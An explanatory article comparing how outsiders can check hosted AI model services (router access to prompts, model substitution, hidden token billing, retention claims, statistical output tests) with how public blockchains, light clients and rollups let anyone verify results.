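# What Outsiders Can Verify About Hosted AI Computation, Compared with Public Blockchains

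## What there is to verify when someone else runs the model

Most people who use a large AI model send text over the internet to a company, the provider, which runs the model on its own servers and sends text back. Verifying hosted AI computation means establishing from outside what the provider's machines did with a request. A verifier is anyone outside the provider who tries to do this, such as a customer, an evaluator, a regulator or a member of the public.

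Someone verifying a hosted model's computation usually has only a prompt, an answer and a bill. On a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep in common, anyone can download the inputs and the rules and recompute the result. Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have worked on a related problem called verifiable computing, in which a weak machine must check the result of a job done by a stronger, untrusted machine with much less work than the job itself would take. Hosted AI makes this harder, because the provider often treats the model as a trade secret and the customer often wants the prompt kept private.

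A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that computes with them. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are pieces about as long as a word or shorter. For each token of an answer, the program calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then draws one. The customer can set some of the rules for the draw, such as the "temperature", which controls how often unlikely tokens are drawn. The program repeats this process roughly 1,000 times for a 1,000-token answer.

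### The path of one request

Suppose a customer pays for "Model M" through a router and receives a 1,000-token answer. A router (also called a relay or reseller) is a company that offers many providers' models through one address, with one bill.

Encryption protects a request between the customer and the router, and again between the router and the provider, but not inside the router. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the router's work step by step. The customer's encrypted connection ends at the router, which decrypts the request, checks the customer's key, picks one of its own accounts with a provider, and sends the request on with that account's credential over a new encrypted connection. It then passes the answer back and records the token usage. For the duration of the request, the router holds everything in plain text, including any passwords in the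 prompt. It can rewrite any of this text, and the customer cannot tell a rewritten answer from the original.

The request may pass through more software at the provider's end before it reaches the model. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for tracing answers along such paths, lists gateways, logging programs and middleware that inserts default settings or policy text. The provider may also not know who its users are. The security firm Team Cymru counted more than 80,000 relays that help users in China reach American models. According to Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026), the provider sees only the relay, which hides the users' identities and locations.

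| Party | Sees | Does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Own prompt and settings, the answer, the reported model name and token counts, the bill | What the router forwarded, which servers ran, what they ran |
| Router | Prompt, answer and credentials in plain text; the provider's reported counts | Anything inside the provider |
| Provider | The request as it arrived, the weights, the whole computation | Who the customer is, what the customer first sent, what the customer finally received |

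Even an honest router makes choices the customer can't see. According to its *provider routing* documentation, the commercial router OpenRouter by default weighs each provider's price, speed and reliability, then picks one at random, with most of the traffic going to the best few. Two identical requests for Model M can therefore go to two different companies.

### Seven claims about one answer

The sale of that one answer carries at least seven claims, and any one of them can be false while the other six hold.

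1. These weights produced the answer. If the provider serves a different, smaller or altered model under the advertised name, that is model substitution. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, write the honest case as $P_{actual}(y \mid x) = P_{spec}(y \mid x)$: for every prompt $x$ the customer might send, each possible answer $y$ has the same probability as under the specified model. The customer's 1,000 tokens are a single draw from that distribution, and many models could have produced them.

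2. The provider ran the weights at the advertised precision. Quantization, which means storing or computing the numbers at lower precision, saves a great deal of money. A model with 70 billion weights fills 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. OpenRouter lets customers filter providers by precision, and one of the values on offer is "unknown".

3. The computation was correct. The right weights on faulty software still give wrong answers. Panin (2026), in *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don't Control*, recounts three infrastructure bugs that Anthropic acknowledged in September 2025. They corrupted responses and misrouted traffic, and one routing error grew to affect 16% of the traffic to the company's Sonnet 4 model.

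4. The provider followed the sampling settings. Under OpenRouter's default routing, a provider that does not support some setting can still receive the request, and simply ignores that setting. Other instructions in a request can go the same way. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays that sell access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. In the first round, four of them returned tool calls (instructions for the customer's own software to carry out) although the requests had forbidden them; in the second round none did.

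5. The token count on the bill is true. The customer can count the 1,000 tokens of the answer. Many models also write out their reasoning first, which the provider hides and charges for. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example of a call with 2,624 reasoning tokens. Had Model M used as many, the bill would cover 3,624 output tokens, of which the customer could count 1,000. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) gives the name "naive inflation" to the plainest abuse, in which the provider just reports a larger number. Input counts are open to doubt too: for identical requests, Wu and colleagues found five relays reporting between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. At one of these they could check the account balance, and the surplus had gone into the bill at the listed price, correct to the cent.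 They could not establish whether the relay had really added text to the prompts or had only changed the number.

6. Nobody kept or read the prompt. Providers usually sell this as "zero data retention". In OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) the promise is that the company does not retain prompts or responses after it has processed a request. The term has soft edges. OpenRouter does not count prompts cached in a provider's working memory as retained, and it planned from October 27, 2026 to screen even zero-retention traffic for child sexual abuse material and to keep flagged content for review where necessary. A stored prompt leaves no mark on the answer.

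7. Nobody did anything else with the machine or the data. Training a new model on the prompt would break this claim, and so would passing the prompt to another firm. The hosting company Novita admitted that a routing mistake had sent some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax's own servers between May 28 and November 11, as ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* reports. Those customers may well have received answers from the right model.

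Weights, precision, correctness and settings all affect the text of the answer. If Model M answers oddly, a verifier cannot tell from the answer alone which of these went wrong, or whether the cause was an inserted instruction or an old cached answer. Claims about the bill, the prompt and other uses of the data can be false without changing a word of the answer, so tests of answer quality will not detect those problems.

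### Five properties that are easy to confuse

Transparency means publishing information. For example, OpenRouter publishes a table of its providers' retention policies, taken from each provider's own terms. Readers can see what each company promises, but they cannot use the table to check whether the company keeps that promise.

A claim is verifiable if a verifier can check it. The customer can run the answer through Model M's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and see whether it comes to 1,000 tokens. If nobody saves the answer, there will be nothing to examine a month later.

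A hosted model's computation is auditable if records of it exist and an examiner can test them. If the provider logs the time, model version and token counts of each request, an accountant can check the invoices against the log. But if the log omits the random numbers used to choose each token, the accountant cannot rerun a request and expect the same text.

A computation is reproducible if a second party can repeat it and get the same result. A researcher can often make this possible by publishing the weights, software, settings, random seed and prompt. Data is confidential if people without permission cannot read it, so publishing the prompt gives up its confidentiality. A bank that runs a model on a disconnected machine in its basement may have excellent confidentiality, but outsiders will know nothing about the machine.

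These properties conflict with each other. For example, the log an examiner would most like to see may be one that a zero-retention provider has promised not to keep.

### Claim, evidence, verifier, trust assumption

A check on any of the seven claims has four parts: the claim, stated specifically enough that it could be false; the evidence; the verifier who examines the evidence; and the trust assumption. The trust assumption is whatever must be true, without anyone checking it, for the evidence to support the claim.

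From July to November 2026, HD Moore and his team at the security firm Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to AI services, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. Each prompt contained a unique bait secret, such as a web address or a login key for Amazon's cloud. Moore put each secret into only one request to one provider, UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports, citing Ars Technica. Any use of a secret therefore meant that some person or program outside the intended processing had obtained the prompt. Thieves took a couple of hundred of the cloud keys and used them for tens of thousands of calls. One Chinese laboratory's systems opened the secret web addresses after about two-thirds of the prompts that were sent to its models and marked "no data collection" or zero retention.

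Dragos tested the claim that nobody kept or read the prompt by sending an address that existed nowhere else. A visit to that address was evidence against the claim, assuming the secrets had not leaked from Dragos itself. This kind of evidence can refute the claim but can hardly confirm it, because someone may have read a secret without using it yet. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes a case in which someone in China opened a link 24 days after the researchers had sent it. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that OpenRouter responded to the results by removing three providers and withdrawing zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some of them as a precaution.

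Much of the evidence about hosted AI convinces only one party. Moore knows first-hand that he used each secret once, but everyone else has to take his word for it or repeat the experiment. Similarly, the customer's encrypted connection assures the customer that the answer came from the router. But both ends of the connection hold the same session keys, so the customer could have forged the saved record, and a stranger who sees it has no reason to believe it. Evidence can convince everyone only if outsiders can check it and the person showing it could not have made it up.

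### Hashes, signatures, commitments and Merkle trees

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, for example, gives 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two different inputs with the same hash, a property called collision resistance. Anyone who has the hash of Model M's weights can therefore check whether a file is the right one, even if it fills hundreds of gigabytes. But the customer never receives the file that the server loaded, so connecting the hash to a running machine takes another mechanism, such as attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of the software it loaded.

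A digital signature uses a pair of keys, a private one that the signer keeps secret and a public one that the signer publishes. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a valid one for a new message, however many signed messages they have seen. If the provider signed the request it received together with the answer, the model name and the token count, the router could no longer alter them unnoticed, and the customer could show the signed bundle to a court or to another customer. The verifier still has to trust that the public key belongs to the provider and that nobody has stolen the private key. A signature proves only that the provider made the statement, which may still be false.

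A commitment lets the owner of some data fix it now and reveal it later. The owner picks a long random number $r$, computes $c = H(r \,\|\, m)$, the hash of $r$ joined to the message $m$, and publishes $c$. Later the owner reveals $r$ and $m$, and anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches $c$. Collision resistance stops the owner from swapping in another message. The random number keeps the message secret until it is revealed. Without it, someone who suspected the message was "yes" or "no" could hash both and compare them with $c$.

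A Merkle tree commits to a long list with a single hash and lets the owner reveal one item without the others. For example, the provider can add 24 blanks to the 1,000 tokens of the customer's answer to make 1,024 items, or $2^{10}$. It hashes each item together with a separate random number, because otherwise someone could identify a token by hashing every token in the vocabulary and comparing the results. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512 hashes. Repeating this leaves 256, and after ten rounds in total only one hash remains, called the root. The provider signs or publishes the root.

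To prove later that a token was at position 700, the provider sends the token, its random number and ten sibling hashes, one for each level of the tree. The verifier hashes the token with its random number, joins the result to the first sibling, hashes again, and repeats this with each remaining sibling. The position number determines which hash goes on the left at each step. After ten steps, the result must equal the root. The ten siblings take $10 \times 32 = 320$ bytes, while the full list of 1,024 hashes would take 32,768. Doubling the list adds one sibling, so about a million items need 20 siblings, or 640 bytes.

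Such a proof establishes that an item belongs to the list behind the root, but not that the item is true. This limitation affects attempts to audit hidden reasoning tokens. *CoIn* (2025) proposed a hash tree over numerical fingerprints of those tokens, so that a trusted auditor could check the billed count, along with a test of whether the hidden text was relevant to the question. In its experiments, the method caught inflated counts with a success rate of up to 94.7%. *Token Inflation* (2026) then reported that a provider could inflate the count by 1,469% on average without detection by filling the tree with plausible reasoning that was reused or fabricated. The hashes in such a tree are all correct, but they only bind the provider to a list of tokens that it wrote. The auditor still has to assume that the list came from the model's work on the customer's question, which is what is in dispute.

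## How public blockchains let anyone check a result

A public blockchain publishes the inputs and the rules behind its Merkle roots, so outsiders can recompute each root to check it.

Bitcoin was the first payment system to let anyone check the results. *Bitcoin*, a 2008 paper published under the pseudonym Nakamoto, proposed electronic cash that two people could exchange without a bank. A digital signature lets Alice sign a coin over to Bob and lets everyone see that she did, but it does not stop her from also signing the same coin over to Carol. Banks prevent this "double-spending" by keeping the ledger. In Bitcoin, many computers keep copies of the ledger, which grows in blocks. Each block contains a batch of transactions and the hash of the previous block.

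### How a full node checks a block

A full node is a computer that keeps a copy of the ledger's current state and checks every new block against the rules. A Bitcoin node downloads each new block from other nodes and checks that its header, a short summary at the top, refers to a block the node already has. Each Bitcoin payment spends particular amounts that earlier payments created. The node looks up these amounts in its own list of unspent amounts, checks the signatures that authorize spending them, and checks that the payment does not pay out more than it spends. It then removes the spent amounts from the list and adds the new ones. If any payment fails a check, the node rejects the whole block.

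Ethereum keeps accounts instead. Some accounts hold programs, called smart contracts, which people run by sending them transactions, so checking a block also means running code. If $\sigma_t$ is the state at some moment (every balance, every program and all the data the programs have stored), a transaction $T$ produces the next state:

$$\sigma_{t+1} = \Upsilon(\sigma_t, T)$$

The function $\Upsilon$ is deterministic, which means that the same state and the same transaction give the same next state on every machine. The node goes through these steps:

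1. It downloads the block. It already holds the state that the previous block left behind.
2. It checks the header, including the previous block's hash, the block number and the time.
3. For each transaction, it works out from the signature which account sent it. It checks that the account can afford the transaction, and that the transaction's serial number is the next one for that account, so that nobody can replay an old payment.
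4. It runs the transactions in order, including any contract code, and updates the state.
5. It computes the Merkle root of the new state and compares this with the state root in the header.

The Ethereum Foundation's execution specification requires a node to verify all parts of a block's contents before adding the block to the chain. The other half of Ethereum's software handles agreement between nodes. Under its rules, a block that triggers any error is invalid, and the node must undo any changes it had begun to make, according to eth2book's *Part 3*, an annotated edition of those rules.

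Suppose Alice has 10 coins, and a block producer publishes a state root computed as if she had 1,000. Every full node will calculate a different root and reject the block, no matter who signed it. An Ethereum block must currently contain the root of the state after its own transactions before other participants can vote for it. An Ethereum Improvement Proposal would move that root to the following block, because computing it in time slows block production.

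Determinism restricts what a contract can do. A contract cannot fetch a web page, because two nodes might fetch different versions and then compute different roots. It also has no private source of randomness and calculates only with whole numbers.

Node owners also trust their software and the cryptography. A new node could replay Ethereum's entire history, but owners usually start from a recent block hash from someone they trust. The node downloads that block's state, checks that it matches the state root, and recomputes only the blocks that follow.

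### Validity, order and availability

A working blockchain gives its users three guarantees: every step followed the rules (validity), everyone has the same sequence of steps (order), and anyone can get the data needed to check the steps (availability). A full node checks validity itself but relies on other participants for the order.

If Alice signs the same 10 coins over to both Bob and Carol, either payment would be valid alone, and recomputing them can't show which should count. The nodes settle this through a procedure called consensus. Bitcoin uses proof of work, in which computers called miners race to find a number that gives the block header an unusually low hash, which takes a great many guesses. Nodes follow the chain with the most work behind it. Nakamoto points out in *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper*, the message that announced the design, that a node can leave, come back later, and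 use that chain as its record of what it missed.

An attacker who wants to reverse a payment has to build a rival chain and overtake the honest one. If honest miners find the next block with probability $p$ and the attacker finds it with probability $q < p$, an attacker who is $z$ blocks behind has a $(q/p)^z$ chance of ever catching up. An attacker with 10% of the computing power who is six blocks behind has a chance of $(1/9)^6$, or about one in 531,000. An attacker with more than half of the power always catches up eventually. Ethereum dropped mining in 2022, and its blocks now come from validators, who deposit ether (Ethereum's currency), vote on blocks, and lose some of the deposit if they sign contradictory votes.

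A consensus failure shows the difference between validity and order. According to the *Stage 1 update* from L2BEAT, a group that tracks and rates systems built on Ethereum, a dishonest majority of validators could keep chosen transactions out of the chain for as long as it remained a majority. It could not take idle money from someone's account, because moving the money requires the owner's signature, which every full node checks.

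A full node checks that a block's data is available as a by-product of running its transactions. If someone publishes a header and withholds the transactions, the node has nothing to run, so it does not accept the block. People who do not download everything need another method, such as random sampling. The data is first spread over many pieces with an error-correcting code, so that any half of the pieces is enough to rebuild the whole. To make the data unrecoverable, someone must withhold more than half of them. Each piece that a node requests at random is then missing with a probability of more than one half, so the chance that $k$ requests all succeed is below $2^{-k}$, or less than 0.1% for ten requests. Ethereum uses a scheme of this kind, PeerDAS, for the data of the rollups described below.

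Blockchain history that is available today may not be available in ten years. According to the Ethereum Foundation's specification, a node in theory needs to store only the most recent 255 blocks to process new ones, so older history depends on people who choose to keep it.

Outsiders usually cannot check the validity of a hosted language model's output because the data they would need is not available. The provider of Model M, for example, keeps the weights private, so outsiders cannot recompute its outputs.

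### What a light client takes on trust

A phone cannot easily run a full node, so Nakamoto's paper describes a lighter check called simplified payment verification. The phone stores only the block headers, which are 80 bytes each, or about 4.2 megabytes a year at one block every ten minutes. The phone checks that the headers link up and carry enough proof of work, then requests a Merkle proof from any full node that a payment is in a particular block.

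This check shows the phone's user that miners spent computing power on a block containing the payment, but not that the payment was valid. If miners put a payment of non-existent coins into a block, full nodes would reject the block, but the phone would accept it for as long as those miners' chain had more proof of work than any competing chain. The user therefore has to trust that the miners who control most of the mining power follow the rules.

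An Ethereum light client relies on a committee of 512 validators, which the protocol redraws about every 27 hours. The client checks that a large majority of the committee signed a recent header. It can then ask any server for an account balance and a Merkle proof linking that balance to the state root in the header. If the server returns a false balance, the proof will not match the root. The client still has to trust that the committee did not sign a header with a false root, and that its own owner chose a genuine starting point.

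Many wallets check less than this and display whatever balance a company's server returns. Their users know about as little first-hand as the customer of Model M does, although any of them could install a full node and check the balance themselves.

### Optimistic rollups

If every node repeats every computation, the network can do only as much as its ordinary nodes can keep up with. Rollups, also called layer 2s, avoid this limit. Each is a separate ledger whose operator runs the transactions on its own machines and reports the results to Ethereum. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual parts. A "sequencer" puts users' transactions in order and publishes them in compressed batches, and a "proposer" posts the new state root to a contract on Ethereum. Another contract, the bridge, holds users' deposits and pays them out according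 to the latest accepted root, so an operator who could get a false root accepted could empty the bridge.

An optimistic rollup accepts a state root unless somebody challenges it within a fixed period. On the largest one, Arbitrum One, anyone can propose a root by depositing 3,600 ether, which they lose if the root turns out to be wrong. L2BEAT's *Arbitrum One* explains that the two sides in a dispute split the computation into smaller and smaller parts until they reach the first instruction they disagree on. A contract on Ethereum then executes only that instruction and determines the winner. In principle, a dispute about a trillion instructions takes about 40 halvings, since $2^{40}$ is roughly a trillion.

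One honest challenger is enough, but that challenger must have the data, notice the false root, afford the deposits, and get a transaction into Ethereum before the deadline. L2BEAT warns that a rich attacker might win on Arbitrum One by opening so many disputes that the defenders run out of money for deposits.

The length of the challenge period depends on how long someone could keep a challenge out of Ethereum's blocks. For years the standard was seven days. If a majority of validators blocked the challenge, everyone else would have to split off into a new version of Ethereum without them. L2BEAT allows about six days to detect such an attack and organise the split, and one day for the dispute itself.

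In April 2026 L2BEAT lowered its minimum challenge period to five days for rollups in the middle tier of its rating system. It reasoned that a council can override these rollups anyway, and that this is the more likely danger. One of the five days protects against an attacker who bribes validators to keep a challenge out. Ethereum produces 7,200 blocks a day, and the attacker has to outbid the challenger's fee in every one, so a fee of about $14 million would exhaust a $100 billion bribery fund within a day. The other four days allow for network failures, and are eight times the 12 hours that Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, had suggested based on the network's worst failures so far.

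Arbitrum One's period is six days and eight hours. It had fallen below the old minimum by accident, because the developers assumed 13 seconds per block and Ethereum now takes 12. Base, a rollup that the exchange Coinbase started, has cut its period from seven days to five, according to Base's *Faster Withdrawals*.

### Validity rollups

In a validity rollup, the operator sends each batch with a cryptographic proof that the new state root follows from the old one under the rollup's rules. A contract on Ethereum checks the proof with far less computation than running the batch would take. Nobody has to watch for fraud, and withdrawals do not have to wait for a challenge period. The section on cryptographic proofs explains how a short proof can cover a long computation.

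The proof shows only that an update is valid. Ishmaev and colleagues note that a company running both the sequencer and the prover still cannot rewrite balances, provided that the contract requires a proof and the data are public. But it can ignore a user's transactions or stop operating. Users also need the data even when every proof is correct. To withdraw 10 coins, Alice must provide a Merkle proof that her balance is under the current root, which she cannot build if the operator withholds the rest of the tree.

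Base has combined several methods of checking results since May 26, 2026, according to L2BEAT. Each proposed result comes with an attestation from a trusted execution environment, a type of isolated hardware covered in a later section. Anyone can then add a zero-knowledge proof that supports or disputes the proposal, as Base's documentation explains. When both kinds of evidence agree, users wait one day instead of five.

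### Who can override the proofs

The contracts that check these proofs are programs, and in most rollups someone can replace them. Ishmaev and colleagues took a snapshot of L2BEAT's data on 129 layer-2 projects in July 2025.

| Condition | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can replace the contracts instantly, so users have no time to leave | 111 | 86.0% |
| Only approved parties can post state roots, so withdrawals freeze if they stop | 65 | 50.4% |
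| The data needed to rebuild the state are not on the chain | 35 | 27.1% |
| Nothing stops an invalid state root | 32 | 24.8% |
| Users cannot force a transaction through if the sequencer fails or refuses it | 17 | 13.2% |

The table gives tiny and huge projects equal weight. It also shows what could happen rather than what has happened. Of the 32 incidents that the researchers collected for 2022 to 2025, 19 were sequencer failures and slowdowns, and few involved upgrades. The researchers still rank instant upgrades as a high priority, because a malicious upgrade could take all the funds before anyone had time to withdraw.

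The larger rollups do better. L2BEAT's *Stages Framework* sorts rollups by who has final control. At Stage 0, a few parties have full control. At Stage 1, the proof system determines the result, but a Security Council can overrule it if at least 75% of its members agree. At Stage 2, the council may intervene only for errors that the chain itself can detect, and users get at least 30 days to leave before any other unwanted upgrade. Bankless reported that when L2BEAT tightened its definitions in mid-2025, only 26 of 136 projects kept their status as layer 2s, and eight of them reached Stage 1. On May 27, 2026, growthepie, a data site with its own maturity scale, rated five of 25 chains "maturing" and the other 20 lower.

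Arbitrum One is at Stage 1. According to L2BEAT, an ordinary upgrade goes through a series of delays that give users ten days to exit. Nine of the twelve council members can skip these delays and change any of the contracts immediately. They used this power on May 24, 2026, to fix a fault that could have blocked the rollup's governance.

A decent argument for keeping such powers is that proof systems have bugs. OP Mainnet, another large rollup, opened its fraud proofs to everyone on June 10, 2024. On August 16 it switched them off because of bugs, and for a time only its foundation could propose or challenge results, according to L2BEAT's *Stages update*. If nobody had been able to switch the system off, an attacker might have exploited the bugs first. L2BEAT stresses that a Stage 2 rollup can be very unsafe if its code is poor. A council makes sense while bugs are the greater danger, but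 users then rely on the honesty of nine people as well as on mathematics.

Some of the money on a rollup also depends on other parties. In April 2026, L2BEAT's *Value Secured* listed $15.16 billion in assets on Arbitrum One and marked 51% of them as carrying additional trust assumptions. That share equals the $7.74 billion that had arrived through outside bridges, whose operators users must trust separately.

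### What universal recomputation costs

On Ethereum itself, every full node repeats every computation, so a network of 10,000 nodes would do the same work 10,000 times. The inputs must be public, because nobody can recompute a result from data they can't see. Everyone could read a prompt sent to a contract in plain text, along with the model's weights.

Ethereum also limits computation. Each instruction costs a set amount of "gas", which the sender pays for, and each block has a gas limit. Without a limit, one endless loop could halt every node. The block limit rose from 45 million to 60 million in November 2025, according to The Block's *Ethereum raises block gas limit to 60M* (2025), and ChainCatcher's *Ethereum Glamsterdam upgrade goal* still gave it as about 60 million in June 2026. The planned Glamsterdam upgrade is meant to allow a limit of 200 million.

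The Ethereum Foundation postponed a trial of that upgrade, which would have raised the limit to 200 million on a test network in October 2026, because some existing contracts could run out of gas and fail under the new price list for instructions. Ng reports in *Ethereum devs set Glamsterdam's Hoodi rollout for mid-December after delays* that the upgrade will now reach the real network in mid-January 2027 at the earliest.

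These limits allow a rough estimate of what it would take to run a language model as a contract. Take a model with 70 billion weights. For each token, the program multiplies every weight by some number and adds the product to a running total. On Ethereum a multiplication costs 5 gas and an addition 3, which makes 8 gas per weight:

$$70 \times 10^9 \times 8 = 5.6 \times 10^{11} \text{ gas per token}$$

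$$\frac{5.6 \times 10^{11}}{6 \times 10^7} \approx 9{,}333 \text{ blocks} \approx 31 \text{ hours}$$

A 1,000-token answer would take about three and a half years, during which Ethereum could do nothing else. If the block gas limit were raised to 200 million and each operation still used the same amount of gas, it would take 389 days. The model would also have to be stored on the chain first. Storing data as contract code uses 200 gas per byte, so without that increase, 140 gigabytes of weights would fill every block for about 65 days.

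The estimate leaves out reading the weights from storage and all the work besides multiplying and adding, which would make the true figure higher. A clever programmer might lower it by a factor of ten by packing several small weights into each of the 256-bit numbers Ethereum calculates with, but the answer would still take months. Ethereum's developers could add a special instruction for this kind of arithmetic with a low fee, but then every node would need to hold the 140 gigabytes of weights and have the hardware to process them within seconds. Few people could afford to run such a node, so the network would lose the independent checkers that made it worth using.

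### What a full node cannot settle

A full node can check that a result follows from the inputs and the code, but not that inputs from outside the chain are true. Suppose a contract holds one ether as security for a loan and sells it if the price of ether falls below $1,500. The contract cannot look up the price, so it relies on a service called an oracle to post it in a transaction. If the oracle posts $200 by mistake when ether is trading at $2,000, the contract sells the borrower's ether, and every full node confirms that the sale follows from the code and the posted price. The signature on the transaction shows who posted the price, which helps in assigning blame afterwards. Many contracts use the median price from several reporters so that one mistake does no harm, but this fails if most of the reporters copy their prices from the same faulty exchange. The chain's own data cannot establish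 whether an outside fact is true, a limitation known as the oracle problem.

Upgradable contracts raise a different difficulty because their code can change. Ishmaev and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which users send transactions to a "proxy" contract at a fixed address, which passes them to a second contract containing the program. Whoever holds the upgrade key can point the proxy to a different program, so a user who has read the code may later run different code at the same address. Anyone can see the change on the chain and inspect the new code, whereas a customer of a hosted model gets no such record when the provider changes what runs under the name "Model M". But seeing a malicious upgrade does little for users who have already lost their money, so the delay before an upgrade takes effect matters more than its visibility.

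A token "backed by dollars" is only partly on the chain. Suppose a company issues a billion tokens and promises to redeem each one for a dollar. Anyone can count the tokens, trace every transfer, and see at once if the company creates more. A token holder who runs a full node can therefore check exactly how much the company owes. But the dollars are in a bank account, so the holder has to rely on a bank statement or an accountant's report for evidence that the company can pay.

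Some contracts are hard to understand even though anyone can run them. Programmers write contracts in a human-readable language, and a compiler turns this source code into bytecode, a long series of elementary instructions. Ethereum stores and runs only the bytecode. If the developers publish the source, anyone can compile it again with the same compiler and settings and check that the result matches the code on the chain. A match shows that this is the right source, but someone still has to read it and look for flaws. If the developers don't publish the source, every node can still confirm each result, but it is hard to tell what the program is for. Analysts can partly reconstruct the source, without the original names and comments, but they may miss instructions that, for example, let the owner withdraw everyone's money. Users can also test transactions on a private copy of the chain, but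 this shows only how the contract behaves on the inputs they try.

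## Testing a service by its outputs alone

A customer of a hosted model has less to work with than someone studying an unexplained smart contract, who can disassemble the bytecode and replay the chain. The customer can only send prompts, read the replies, and treat them as a statistical sample.

If the model's developer has published its weights, the verifier can run a reference model, which is a trusted copy, and compare the two. A single answer is only one draw, so the verifier collects many and asks whether they come from the same probability distribution as the reference model's. With $P$ for the reference model's probabilities and $Q$ for the service's, the claim under test is

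$$H_0: \; Q(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ in the test}$$

The verifier chooses a false-alarm rate, usually 5%, which is the chance of rejecting $H_0$ when it is true. The test's power is the chance of rejecting $H_0$ when the service does differ. A rejection shows that something differs, but not which part of the service is responsible. If the test does not reject $H_0$, the service may still differ in a way the test was too weak to detect. Either result applies to the service during the test and does not establish which model wrote any particular answer.

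### Comparing two samples of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, treated the problem as a two-sample test. The verifier collects answers to the same prompts from the service and the reference model. For two answers to one prompt, let $k(y, y')$ be the number of positions at which both have the same token. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the average agreement within each sample with the average agreement between them:

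$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y'_P)] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q, y'_Q)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_Q)]$$

Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, two service answers agree at 14, and a reference answer and a service answer agree at 9. The statistic is then $12 + 14 - 2 \times 9 = 8$. If both samples came from one distribution, the three averages would be equal apart from chance, and the statistic would be close to zero. To see how large it gets by chance, the verifier can draw both samples from the reference model, compute the statistic, and repeat this with new samples, say 1,000 times. A service fails at the 5% level if its statistic is larger than 95% of these values.

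Gao and colleagues tried to detect alterations to five models from their outputs alone, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. The test had a median power of 77.4%, so it missed a typical alteration about one time in four. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit precision.

Commercial services often return plain text instead of separate tokens, so the verifier has to compare characters, which makes the test less likely to detect a changed model. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the test still always detected a 4-bit version and models from other families. It detected a switch to the 70-billion-weight model of the same generation 75% of the time. It detected an 8-bit version 7% of the time, barely more than the false-alarm rate.

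In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies, each selling one of four Llama models. They flagged a service only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference. Eleven failed, including all four of Perplexity's, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. (Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together; they disclose this and state that Together did not see the results before publication.) Each audit cost less than a dollar.

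Some of the differences were large. Output from Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from that of Meta's weights as output from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Perplexity's answers varied less than they should have, but a lower temperature, altered weights or stored answers could all have that effect. A service that fails the test doesn't necessarily give worse answers. On a set of programming tasks, distance from the reference correlated only moderately with the difference in accuracy. The test is weak at detecting 8-bit weights, so some of the 20 services that passed may have used them.

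### Ranking each answer against the reference

An audit that sends the same prompt ten times is easy to notice, and a provider that notices it could answer those prompts with the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) proposes a test that sends each prompt only once and takes the prompts from real conversations.

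The verifier gets one answer per prompt from the service and many from the reference model, then scores how surprising each answer is. At each position, the reference model ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer. The verifier computes the ranks with its own copy of the reference model, so the service only has to return text.

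Take a four-token answer whose tokens have ranks 1, 1, 3 and 2. Its score is

$$s = \frac{\ln 1 + \ln 1 + \ln 3 + \ln 2}{4} \approx 0.45$$

Suppose ten reference answers to the same prompt score 0, 0, 0.17, 0.17, 0.35, 0.45, 0.45, 0.52, 0.62 and 0.90. Five are below 0.45 and two tie with it. The verifier breaks ties with a random number $U$ between 0 and 1. If $U$ comes out as 0.3, the answer's relative rank is

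$$r = \frac{5 + 0.3 \times 2}{10} = 0.56$$

This number means nothing alone. But if the service runs the reference model, the values of $r$ for many prompts will spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the service runs a substitute that often picks tokens the reference model considers unlikely, too many values will lie near 1. The verifier sorts the $n$ values and measures their departure from even spacing with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

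$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left( r_{(k)} - \frac{k - 0.5}{n} \right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

Here $r_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest value, and $(k - 0.5)/n$ is where it would lie if the spacing were perfectly even.

Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts, so an audit took 100 calls to the service and 10,000 short answers from the local copy. They also considered providers that send only some requests to the substitute. They scored each test by its power, averaged over every share of substituted requests from none to all. A test that flagged a substitution at random 5% of the time would score 0.05.

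| Substitute | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B at 4 bits | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B at 4 bits | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B at 8 bits | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B at 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.090 |
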